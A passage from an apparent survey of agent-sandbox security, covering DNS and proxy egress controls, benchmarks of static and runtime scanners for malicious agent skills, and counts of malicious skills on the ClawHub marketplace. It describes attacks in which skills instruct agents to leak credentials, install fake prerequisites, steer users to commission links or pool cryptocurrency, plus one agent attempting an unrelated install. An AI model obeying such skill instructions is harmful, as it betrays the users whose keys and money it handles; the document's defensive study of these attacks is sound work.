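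A proxy can permit access to only part of a site. In the training system described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the proxy decrypts traffic so that its rules can match the host, the path within the site and the type of request. For example, the system's machine-learning tasks can download models from Hugging Face but not datasets. In the library example, the developer could permit downloads from the package registry and refuse uploads. A download request still carries some information in the address it asks for, but that information goes to the registry's operator rather than to a server the attacker chooses.

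Detailed rules take work to write, and a mistake stops the agent from doing its job. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy has an audit mode that logs the requests a policy would refuse but lets them through, so an operator can correct the rules before enforcing them. The proxy can also apply one policy while it prepares the sandbox and a stricter one before the agent's first command. Installing software often needs more network access than the task does, so the switch removes access the agent has no legitimate use for.

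### Defences and what they record

The defences against both kinds of leak differ in what they prevent and in the evidence they leave behind.

| Defence | What it prevents | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside lookups | Leaks through DNS | Failed attempts, if something logs them | Leaks to permitted addresses |
| Resolver limited to approved names | Lookups of all other names | Each refused name and its time | Outsiders' names under an approved domain |
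| Resolver log | Nothing | Each name and its time | Nothing that uses the resolver, but someone has to read it |
| Detection of unusual lookups | Nothing, unless it can also block | Alerts on suspicious lookups | Small or slow leaks |
| Proxy rules on path and request type | Unwanted functions of permitted sites | Each request in detail | Misuse of permitted functions |

### Removing outside lookups

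A sandbox doesn't need DNS if a proxy makes all its connections. The program sends the proxy a site's name, and the proxy checks it against a list of permitted names before looking it up, so a name that isn't on the list never leaves the computer. *Flowsh* (2026), a shell for agents that tracks where data goes, suits this approach because its sandbox has no direct external network access, only a connection to a monitoring proxy. The Claude app's sandbox also had a proxy, but DNS lookups could bypass it.

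Another system for confining agents' code, *Sandlock* (2026), looks up the approved names once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the resulting addresses for the whole run, so the agent's programs don't need to query an outside resolver. The method can't handle an entry that covers every name under a domain, and a long run may lose contact with a service that changes its address.

Some strict designs still allow DNS lookups. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a way to secure agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The design blocks all traffic by default, then permits a short list of destinations and the cluster's own DNS server. Such a server normally forwards lookups for names it doesn't know to outside servers, so data can still leak through DNS unless the operator also restricts what the server forwards.

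### A resolver that answers only approved names

Gebala tested such a restriction in AgentCore's VPC mode, which AWS had recommended for complete isolation. Gebala first set up a private network with no route to the internet. Connections to outside sites failed, but lookups of outside names succeeded because Amazon's resolver answers them for any private network by default. Gebala then added a DNS firewall, a filter on the resolver, that permitted only names under Amazon's own domain. The same code could no longer look up outside names but could still find the AWS services it needed.

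This was one engineer's test in one region, and Gebala did not set up a server to confirm that data could leave before the change. However, Unit 42 and BeyondTrust had already shown data leaving in sandbox mode, and a before-and-after comparison on the same setup is good evidence that the filter works. AWS had recommended the same firewall to Unit 42, but as an option that customers have to configure. A customer who switched to VPC mode without configuring the firewall would not have closed the gap.

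The list of approved names has the same weakness as a list of approved addresses. Gebala permitted everything under Amazon's domain, where outsiders can also rent storage. Gebala points out that a hijacked agent in sandbox mode might copy data to an attacker's S3 storage if its role allowed that, though Gebala did not test this. Network rules that permit all of S3 would not stop the copying, so the customer would have to limit the role to specific S3 buckets.

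A filtering resolver also produces useful alarms, since refused lookups would be rare during a task like the library upgrade. The log gives the name and time, and a kernel record from the same moment can identify the program responsible. If the refused name appears to contain data, the developer should replace any keys the agent could read, even though the filter blocked the lookup, because something in the sandbox was trying to send data out.

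### Detecting unusual lookups

An agent doing web research can't be limited to a short list of domain names. *ANT* (2026), a dataset for inferring what agents do from their network traffic, notes that each web page an agent fetches causes DNS lookups as well as a download. Many of the names looked up will be new to the operator, so a monitor has to judge them by their characteristics.

Borges and Miani compiled 29 such features for ordinary DNS. Some describe the name itself, such as its length, the share of digits and how random its characters look. Others describe all the lookups under one domain, such as their number, their average length and how many fail. A name that carries data tends to be longer and more random than one a person chose, and a large leak needs many lookups under the same domain.

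In a paper at SBSeg 2026, a Brazilian security conference, researchers generated harmless and malicious traffic in a laboratory network, trained three standard classifiers on 80% of it and tested them on the rest. The best classifier raised no false alarms on 962,436 harmless DNS records and missed 2 of 107,778 malicious ones.

A second test used encrypted DNS, which hides the domain names from anyone monitoring the network, so a detector has to rely on the size, timing and direction of the traffic. The two best classifiers each raised one false alarm on 198,423 harmless records and missed 2 of 6,029 malicious ones.

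These rates are almost certainly better than ordinary use would produce. Borges and Miani divided the records at random, so traffic from the same recording session appeared in both training and testing. Records under one domain also share several features, so a malicious record in the test set is easy to recognise from related records in the training set. The harmless traffic consisted of scripted lookups of popular websites, and the malicious traffic on ordinary DNS came from a single tool that sent whole files. An agent that leaked one payment key would produce far less traffic. Borges and Miani say the results don't guarantee similar performance elsewhere, and they propose testing on separate sessions and tools.

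In other studies, too, results depend heavily on the choice of data. *Domainator* (2025) cites an earlier detector with 100% accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar tunnels (DNS channels that carry data). *Domainator*'s own method, which also identifies the malware responsible, did less well on a dataset from another source, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.77 out of 1. *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025) reports 0.98 on the same data with a newer method, and a false positive rate 96% lower than *Domainator*'s. Both studies concern malware, whose lookups may differ from those of a hijacked agent, and neither gives a false positive rate for agents' ordinary work.

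### Measurements on agents' own traffic

In *ShieldNet*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks can be detected from the network traffic of agents' tools. They inserted 29 kinds of attack into the code of 139 real tool servers. Each tool still returned the right answer, so the agent and its user would notice nothing. ShieldNet records the traffic of each tool call, including domain name lookups, and decrypts web requests where it can. It converts this traffic into a list of events, which a small language model trained for the purpose labels as harmless or malicious.

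ShieldNet reached an F1 of 0.995 and flagged 0.8% of harmless tool calls. The F1 is less impressive because about 95% of the cases in the benchmark are attacks. If the test had the same mix, a detector that flagged everything would score about 0.98. The false positive rate is more informative, and it is far lower than that of large general-purpose models, which flagged between 26.5% and 34.4% of the harmless tools when Yuan and colleagues gave them the raw traffic. Still, ShieldNet would raise eight false alarms in every 1,000 harmless calls, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones wherever attacks are rarer than that.

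The headline figures combine network scanning, data theft and contact with an attacker's server, so they are not a detection rate for leaks through DNS. Every attack ran each time the agent called the tool. Yuan and colleagues leave to future work attacks that wait for a condition or send data slowly, which are the hardest cases for a detector that evaluates one call at a time. ShieldNet's F1 fell to between 0.949 and 0.982 on types of attack that were not in its training data.

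For the library upgrade, a short list of approved names is simpler than such a detector and leaves much less to detect.

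## Tests of scanners for malicious skills

A short list of approved domain names and addresses limits where a malicious skill can send data. The skill can still delete files or misuse a permitted service, so it is better for developers to detect it before installing it. Most tools for this are static scanners, which examine a skill's files without running it. Others perform a runtime audit, which runs the skill in a sandbox and checks what it does.

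In published tests, static scanners that rely on fixed rules usually miss most malicious skills. Scanners that add a language model often catch far more but also flag many harmless skills. Runtime audits take longer but have made fewer errors, though mostly in tests by their own developers.

### Why a skill is hard to judge

Antivirus software can compare a skill's scripts with known malware, but a skill also contains instructions to the model. Even harmless skills often tell the agent to install software, run shell commands and read access tokens, which would look alarming elsewhere. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *MalSkillBench* that the difference between malicious and harmless skills usually lies in whether the advertised task justifies such actions. In the library example, reading the payment key would be justified for a skill that runs payment tests but not for one that formats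 documents.

The evidence can also be spread over several files. *"Elementary, My Dear Watson." Detecting Malicious Skills via Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill presented as help with faulty remote connections, in which each step could belong to a legitimate troubleshooting tool. The skill's instructions tell the agent to collect diagnostic files, its settings add the user's cloud credentials to the collection, and its script uploads everything to an outside server.

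A skill may also fetch more material when it runs, which a scanner that reads only the skill's own files won't examine. Of 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from ClawHub, a public marketplace, 607 contained instructions for the user or the agent to install another program first. The visible skill was mostly a wrapper for that program. Whoever controls such a download can also change it after the skill has passed a scan.

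Malware writers also use obfuscation, which makes the purpose of code or instructions harder to recognise without changing their effect. Static scanners lost most of their ability to detect malicious skills when researchers obfuscated the skills.

### Pattern rules and language models as judges

The simplest scanners compare a skill's files with a list of patterns, such as the address of a known malicious server or a command that downloads and immediately runs a program. Each match produces a finding with a severity level. Some scanners also analyse the code's data flow to check whether a value read from a credential file could reach a network request. Neither method needs a language model, and *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured running times of two to eight seconds per skill. The rules are easy to inspect, but they cover only what someone has written a pattern for, and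 a skill's author can phrase a harmful request in plain English in many ways.

Other scanners use a language model to check whether the actions in a skill's description, instructions and scripts fit its stated purpose. This took about 20 to 50 seconds per skill in the same test. The model can recognise a suspicious request that no rule covers. But the skill's author writes the text that the model reads, and Wang and colleagues warn that a harmless-sounding description or an instruction aimed at the model can mislead it.

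The main tools combine these methods differently:

- Cisco's Skill Scanner uses rules by default and can add data-flow analysis or a language model.
- NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyses code, data flow and dependencies, with an optional review by a language model.
- Sentry's Skill Scanner has one mode with rules only and another that adds a language model.
- Snyk Agent Scan checks skills and other agent components. Guo and colleagues class it as rule-based, while Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, describes it as a language model combined with rules.
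- Google's VirusTotal passes files to many antivirus engines.

Bhardwaj quotes a warning from the documentation for Cisco's scanner: "no findings does not mean no risk".

### MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless ones. Of the malicious skills, 3,214 are artificial, 703 are the real ones from ClawHub, and 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners.

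Guo and colleagues made the artificial skills by having a language model insert a known type of attack into an ordinary skill. A coding agent then used the skill in a container while monitors recorded system calls and file changes. The researchers kept a skill only if they found evidence of the intended behaviour. For attacks in code, this usually meant that the record contained a file, command or network address that the attack was supposed to use. They kept 3,214 of 3,757 candidates.

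The check is weaker for the 1,300 artificial skills that attack only through instructions. These skills make few system calls that would reveal an attack, so a second language model judged the agent's reply. This model accepted a skill if the agent either obeyed the harmful instruction or noticed it and refused, so the attacks in this group are recognisable but may not have succeeded. Two researchers reviewed 300 of the artificial skills and agreed with every label.

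The harmless skills are the most downloaded ones on ClawHub that had passed the marketplace's own screening. Guo and colleagues relied on that screening, which may have missed some malicious skills, so a few of the false positives below could be correct alarms.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23% |
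| Cisco, with language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 37% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 620 | 16% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 | 64% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 384 | 10% |
| Sentry, rules only | 28.7% | 548 | 14% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 18.6% | 229 | 6% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 244 | 6% |
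| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 | 21% |

No scanner combined a high detection rate with a low false positive rate. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised its detection rate from 36% to 93% and its false positive rate from 10% to 37%. Skill Security Scan flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. Malicious skills are much rarer in a marketplace than in this test, so most alarms there from the scanners at the top of the table would be false.

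Guo and colleagues also broke down detection by where the attack was.

| Scanner | Harmful code | Harmful instructions | Code and instructions working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

All four scanners had the most trouble with attacks made only of instructions. The hardest type to catch makes the agent put biased or false content in its answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 36% of these attacks and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32%, probably because harmless skills also tell an agent what its answers should contain. *MalSkillBench* says in its abstract that the strongest scanner collapses on instruction attacks, but this is contradicted by its result for Sentry, which caught 97.6% of them.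 Sentry's weakness is false alarms.

The researchers also tried 11 tools made for related problems, five for detecting malicious software packages and six for detecting prompt injection. Each either missed most of the malicious skills or flagged most of the harmless ones, and one flagged every skill in the benchmark. Combining a package scanner with a prompt injection detector didn't help. Flagging a skill when either tool raised an alarm produced too many false positives, and flagging it only when both did generally missed too many attacks.

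### Scores on real malicious skills and on other benchmarks

The ranking changes if the test includes only the 703 real malicious skills. VirusTotal's detection rate rises from 22% to 88% and Snyk's from 29% to 77%, while AI-Infra-Guard's falls from 87% to 74%.

The real skills are much alike, which explains the change. Two accounts published 569 of them, and 609 exist to deliver malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99% of those 609, because antivirus engines are good at recognising known malware, but it caught only 3 of the 33 skills that stole credentials in other ways. A developer who wants protection from the campaigns seen so far could reasonably prefer the score on real skills. That score is of little use for predicting how well a scanner will detect the next campaign. The score on artificial skills doesn't predict that either, because those skills spread attacks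 evenly over 108 combinations of type and method instead of following what attackers do.

Li and colleagues independently ran several scanners on MalSkillBench. Cisco's scanner with a language model had 96% detection and 39% false positives, close to the original result. NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 47% of malicious skills using static analysis and 53% with a language model, with a false positive rate of about 21% in both modes.

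Skill Vetter, a much simpler tool, did better. It is a set of instructions that has an agent review another skill, and in its best configuration it caught 99% of malicious skills and flagged only 4% of harmless ones. On a different benchmark, SkillTrustBench, the same configuration flagged 49% of harmless skills. The false positive rate evidently depends heavily on which harmless skills are tested, so a company should try a scanner on the skills its own staff use before letting it block anything.

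### Comparing a skill with its declared capabilities

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify checks whether a skill could do more than its author declares. This is narrower than checking whether the skill is malicious, but it is precise enough to allow a proof.

The tool considers eight resources: files, the network, environment variables (settings that a computer passes to its programs), the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. Access to each has one of four levels, in the order

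none < read < write < admin.

SkillFortify infers the level a skill needs from its contents. A web address implies at least read access to the network, a request that sends data implies write access to the network, and a shell command implies write access to the shell. Let *I*(*r*) be the inferred level for a resource *r* and *D*(*r*) the declared level. The skill passes if

*I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*) for every resource *r*.

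Suppose a skill for upgrading libraries declares read access to files and the network. If its script sends data to a server, *I*(network) is "write" and *D*(network) is "read", so SkillFortify reports a violation.

Bhardwaj proves that if a skill passes the check, it cannot exceed its declared levels when it runs. The proof assumes that the inferred level is never too low, and it holds only for the kinds of behaviour that the tool models. The analysis may not cover commands or addresses that a skill constructs while it runs. The proof also doesn't rule out theft within the declared limits. A skill that declares read access to files and write access to the network could pass and still send the payment key to a thief. SkillGuard's permission lists have the same weakness. The check also works only if a skill declares its levels, which the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent,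 doesn't require.

In a test on 540 artificial skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. Its false positive rate on skills like these is probably below 1.4% (95% confidence). But the harmless skills were generated to contain nothing malicious, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that real ones, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. SkillFortify caught only four of the eight skills that imitate the name of a trusted skill and none of the eight that share the name of an internal package, since recognising these requires a list of legitimate names.

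The tool's pattern list accounts for all 250 detections. An extra data-flow check added none, though Bhardwaj had expected it to find more. The detection score therefore reflects only pattern matching, and the proof is a separate benefit. Bhardwaj did not run other scanners on the same skills.

### Signals inside the model

*RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for malicious instructions in a skill by measuring how a language model processes the skill. A model produces each word of its reply using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes. Xiao, Tang and colleagues found that a successful malicious instruction draws attention away from the user's request and towards itself.

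RouteGuard first splits the skill's instruction file into sections. It then gives the model the user's request, the skill and a short prompt, for example about whether to use the skill, and takes two measurements without running the skill. The first is high if the reply draws its attention mainly from one section of the skill. The second uses the lists of numbers, called vectors, with which the model represents text internally. If **r** is the vector for the reply, **u** the vector for a section of the skill and **t** the vector for the trusted instructions, RouteGuard calculates

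*g* = cos(**r**, **u**) − cos(**r**, **t**),

where cos is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. A large *g* means that the reply is closer to that section of the skill than to what the user wanted. RouteGuard turns the two measurements into risk scores, takes a weighted average and flags the skill if the result exceeds a threshold.

RouteGuard had a precision of 93% and a recall of 64% on harmful instructions blended into a skill's description. *RouteGuard* reports an F1 of 0.88 for this test, but that precision and recall give 0.76. With a recall of 64%, F1 could not exceed 0.79 even if every alarm were correct. The recalculated score is no better than that of the attention measurement alone, so this test doesn't support combining it with RouteGuard's other measurement. On a set of real malicious skills, RouteGuard had a precision of 64% and a recall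 of 58%.

The method needs a model whose internal values are accessible, which excludes most commercial models. It also examines only the instruction file, so it would need to be paired with a scanner for scripts. Its main advantage is that it targets instruction attacks, which the rule-based scanners in MalSkillBench mostly missed.

### SkillVetBench: static and runtime checks

*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillVetBench, a two-stage benchmark with 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills from ClawHub. A language model first judges each skill from its files, and an agent then runs some of the flagged skills in a container that logs its actions. The paper compares the first stage with VirusTotal and ClawScan, a marketplace scanner.

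| Kind of risk | Skills | Flagged by ClawScan | Flagged by VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended system commands | 27 | 13 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| False or harmful entries in the agent's memory | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Unchecked software installation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Abuse of privileges | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All malicious skills | 78 | 29 | 15 |
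| Harmless skills | 22 | 1 | 2 |

The language model flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. But this result depends heavily on which model is the judge. When Hossain and colleagues tried four models on one set of skills, the share flagged ranged from 35% to 95%. If that set was the same 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% must have flagged at least 17 harmless ones.

The trial runs confirmed harmful behaviour in only 6 of the 78 malicious skills. This is not a fair estimate of what runtime audits can detect. A skill could enter the second stage only if ClawScan or VirusTotal had also flagged it, so at most 44 of the 78 could be confirmed. The agent also ran on an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of its prompts were deliberately hostile, so part of what the log recorded may be exploitable weaknesses in a skill rather than malice by its author.

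In one case, both scanners had flagged an update-installation skill as suspicious. When a user asked a sandboxed agent running on Claude Sonnet for a routine version check, the agent tried to install an unrelated trading program. The attempt failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights, and the agent carried on for another seven minutes. A developer who had seen only the scanners' warnings might have dismissed them as two more false alarms.

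### SkillDetonate's marked placeholders

SkillDetonate bases its verdict entirely on a trial run. An ordinary coding agent uses the skill in a container, and a layer between the container and its files controls what every program can read. Programs can read the skill's own files as usual, but if one tries to read a sensitive file outside the skill, such as a private SSH key, the layer returns a uniquely marked placeholder instead of the contents.

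SkillDetonate then tracks the placeholder by using eBPF to record which processes read and write which files. Once a process has read marked data, SkillDetonate marks every file that process writes, even if the placeholder is no longer recognisable there. The agent also sees only the placeholder, so if the placeholder later appears in one of the agent's commands, SkillDetonate can trace it to its source file. The agent also follows any new instructions the skill produces during the run.

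SkillDetonate checks each skill against two rules. The skill must not send marked data to a network address outside an allowlist, and it must not write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources. A skill that read the payment key and contacted only the payment service would pass if the allowlist included that service. If it sent the key to an address outside the allowlist, SkillDetonate would report it, and the recipient would get a placeholder instead of the real key.

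SkillDetonate's developers tested it on 150 artificial malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, each in its original form and in two disguised versions. It detected 97% of the malicious versions, with little difference between original and disguised ones, and flagged 2% of the harmless versions. The false positive rate is uncertain because the 2% is only 3 false alarms in 150 runs, which covered just 50 different skills. It flagged 1 of the 50 harmless skills in their original form, so the true rate for those could be as high as 11%.

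Tracking the data mainly prevents false alarms. Without it, SkillDetonate still detected 96% of attacks but flagged 16% of harmless skills, because it could no longer distinguish a skill that sent a sensitive file out from one that read the file and used the network for something else.

SkillDetonate detected 87% of the real malicious skills it was tested on from MalSkillBench. Its developers left out 81 of the 703 skills because they could not reproduce the harmful effect in a Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%, which is a more cautious estimate for a developer who can't choose which skills to test.

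Their comparison with Cisco's scanner is hard to interpret. They describe the scanner as the static version but report that it used about 5,600 tokens per skill, so they may have run it with a language model. They also report that it caught 98.6% of the undisguised real skills, while the results of Guo and colleagues imply between 15% and 23% for nearly the same skills.

### What a trial run can miss

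A runtime audit can judge only what happens during the trial. In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but did not act on it. Others depended on a server that no longer existed, or on an account or key that the sandbox lacked. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. A different model or user request might have triggered some of these attacks after installation.

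SkillSentry, Li and colleagues' runtime auditor, tries to make hidden behaviour more likely to appear. A language model first reads the skill, works out what its advertised task requires and lists anything in the files that might go beyond that. SkillSentry then designs a test for each suspicion and adds a suitable decoy, such as a fake credential, to a simulated environment. An agent performs the same task with and without the skill, each time both with and without the decoy. SkillSentry reports a violation only if an action was completed, happened because of the skill and was unnecessary for the task. If a test never reaches the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry records the result as unresolved instead of safe.

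One skill's stated behavior was to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. Skill Vetter accepted this claim. When SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation, the skill deleted them anyway.

SkillSentry caught 95% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench with a 2% false positive rate, and 96% of those in SkillTrustBench with a 4% rate. When Li and colleagues removed the initial reading of the files and relied on undirected trial runs, detection fell to 4% on MalSkillBench and 8% on SkillTrustBench. Most percentages in this comparison are multiples of four, which suggests small samples, but the drop is too large to be chance. A trial run is of little use unless it includes the conditions in which the skill misbehaves. Leaving out the runs without the skill raised the average false positive rate from 3% to 10%.

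These audits are slow and use many model calls. SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds and 14,000 tokens per skill. SkillSentry took 119 seconds on SkillTrustBench and used about 188,000 input tokens per skill, roughly 20 times as many as Cisco's scanner uses with a language model. A developer installing one skill can wait that long, but at SkillDetonate's speed, one machine would need almost four months to check the more than 64,000 ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues report. Many machines could share the work.

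Running only the skills that a static scanner flags saves time. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes an earlier study that collected 98,380 skills and ran 4,287 of them (4.4%) with decoy credentials while recording system calls. This approach makes a large survey practical, but malicious skills that the scanner misses are never run. A marketplace could reduce that risk by also running a random sample of the skills that passed the scan, and by repeating the audit when a skill or the software it downloads changes.

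## Surveys of public skill marketplaces

The likelihood that a skill flagged by a scanner is malicious depends on what share of the scanned skills are malicious. Security companies and academic researchers began measuring that share in early 2026, when people were publishing hundreds of new skills a day. Their figures range from 0.3% to 37%, mostly because they counted different things.

### Vulnerable, suspicious and malicious skills

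A vulnerable skill has a weakness that someone could exploit, though its author may have meant no harm. A suspicious skill has features that call for a closer look, such as access to far more than its task needs. A malicious skill is designed to do harm. In the library example, a skill that accidentally printed the payment key in its test results would be vulnerable, and one that sent the key to its author would be malicious.

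In *Security in AI agent platforms*, the antivirus company ESET reports that it often found risky practices in benign skills, such as mishandling passwords and running files from outside sources.

An academic survey from January 2026, which *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues lists among the predecessors of its own dataset, collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. Its researchers analysed 31,132 of them with static rules and a language model, and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1%. They put the method's precision at 86.7% and its recall at 82.5%. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the true share is about 27%. The researchers also found severe patterns in 5.2% of the skills and took them as strong signs of malicious intent, though patterns in the files don't establish what the developers intended.

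*ClawHavoc* (2026) describes how the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, in early February. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, or 11.9%.

On 5 February, Snyk (2026) published a survey of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Its scanner found critical issues, meaning signs of prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download, in 534 skills (13.4%). Snyk then reviewed some of the flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious.

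| Survey | Skills | What it counted | Who or what decided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic survey | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability | Rules and a language model | 26.1% |
| Koi | 2,857 | Malicious skills | A researcher checked each one | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Any security issue | Scanner | 36.8% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Critical issues | Scanner | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious skills | Researchers checked some flagged skills | 1.9% |

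Even the two counts of confirmed malicious skills are not comparable. Koi and Snyk examined much the same marketplace in the same week, yet the share of skills Koi confirmed as malicious is six times Snyk's. Snyk's researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, so their count of 76 is a minimum.

Snyk and Koi were probably counting many of the same skills, which may be why Snyk's 13.4% is close to Koi's 11.9%. Most of the malicious skills that Koi found contained instructions for the user to install a fake prerequisite, and Snyk's most common critical finding was a suspicious download, in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills.

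Snyk also reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But its researchers found those skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so they would rarely have seen any it missed. The detectors flagged none of the 100 popular skills from skills.sh. With a sample of that size, the false positive rate could still be about 3%, and it could be higher for less polished skills.

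### What Snyk's figure of 1,467 counts

Snyk found prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub's skills. A table in its article lists 1,467 skills with "any security issue", which includes skills that merely read public web pages or can access a bank account. The article's headline wrongly refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills.

The 1,467 skills almost certainly include the 534 critical ones, although the full report, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, is ambiguous in a slightly different way. It describes the 1,467 as having an issue "of another severity level", which could mean that they come on top of the 534, so that about half of all the skills had an issue. But the preceding sentence introduces the figure as a count of skills with an issue at any level, and the article's table supports that reading.

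Another figure in Snyk's article is unreliable. The article says that 10.9% of ClawHub's skills contain secrets such as API keys, but the technical report gives 0.7%. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later version by the same researchers (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), also gives 0.7%, which fits much better with their separate count of 34 skills. The 10.9% matches the share of skills with suspicious downloads, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

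### ClawHavoc

Koi attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to what appears to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. These skills used nearly identical tactics under different names. They included 111 tools for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 29 with names that resembled ClawHub's. Another 28 posed as automatic updaters, similar to what the developer in the library example might search for. The other six malicious skills used different methods. One, a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside site.

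Several organisations counted the same wave of malicious skills, so adding their numbers together would count many skills more than once. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026), dated 2 February, reports hundreds of malicious skills, including 314 from one publisher. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports more than 230 on ClawHub and the code-hosting site GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. According to Unit 42, the security company Bitdefender reported malicious payloads in about 17% of the skills it had analysed.

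The rates of malicious skills from this period reflect a few prolific attackers more than skill authors in general. One person with a script can publish hundreds of copies of a malicious skill in a day, and each copy raises the marketplace's share of malicious skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted copies under different names or accounts as separate skills, and attribute more than 40 skills to one account that seems to have generated them automatically.

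On 16 February, Koi updated its count to 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the marketplace grew even faster.

### ClawHub's checks

In early February, anyone with an instruction file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub without review, according to Snyk. After the ClawHavoc findings, ClawHub added checks by VirusTotal and by its own system, ClawScan.

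According to the security company Penligent, ClawHub checks each new skill with VirusTotal. It packages the skill, computes a hash (a short code that identifies the exact contents) and looks the hash up in VirusTotal's records. If there is no adequate earlier result, it uploads the package. Code Insight, a language model at VirusTotal, also analyses the package. ClawHub can then approve a skill that seems harmless, put a warning on a suspicious one or block a malicious one. It repeats the scan daily, which can catch malicious files that antivirus engines did not recognise at first.

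In a search between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the findings on 25 June. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases don't show how often ClawHub's checks failed.

Two of the five, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for financial traders and installed a program that steals passwords from Macs. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, which researchers had described more than three months earlier. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Missing a known pattern is the most worrying of Unit 42's findings. A third skill delivered the original campaign's malware and was still available in mid-May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March.

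The remaining two abused the agent's position as an adviser or a buyer:

- One presented itself as a guide to banks and brokers, but told the agent always to recommend products through links that earned its author a commission. The author could change the products at any time after installation.
- The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

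Neither needs malware on the user's computer, so both are hard for an antivirus engine to recognise. OpenClaw removed all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

On 1 June, ClawHub announced a partnership with NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector now also scans the skills. ClawScan combines the scanners' results with information about the publisher and the skill's history. A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues write that cryptographic signing of approved skills is still a proposal at ClawHub.

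### ClawHub Security Signals

Koc and colleagues released the results of these checks for 67,453 skills, the latest public versions on ClawHub as of 31 May 2026. ClawScan classified 61.9% as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3%, or 206 skills, as malicious. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' tools.

They warn against reading 0.3% as the share of malicious skills. A language model assigned the labels, and people have not checked most of them. The dataset also leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed. For both reasons, the fall from Koi's 11.9% doesn't show how much safer the marketplace had become.

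The "malicious" label covers more than theft and malware. ClawScan applied it to a browser tool whose author advertised bypassing websites' bot detection. Such a tool doesn't necessarily harm the person who installs it, but ClawHub may reasonably refuse to distribute it.

The study mainly measures how far three scanners agree: VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a static analyzer based on pattern rules. ClawHub uses SkillSpector to judge what a skill's instructions and declared capabilities would allow. The next table shows how many skills each scanner flagged, grouped by ClawScan's verdict.

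| Flagged by | Clean (41,743) | Suspicious (25,504) | Malicious (206) | All (67,453) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
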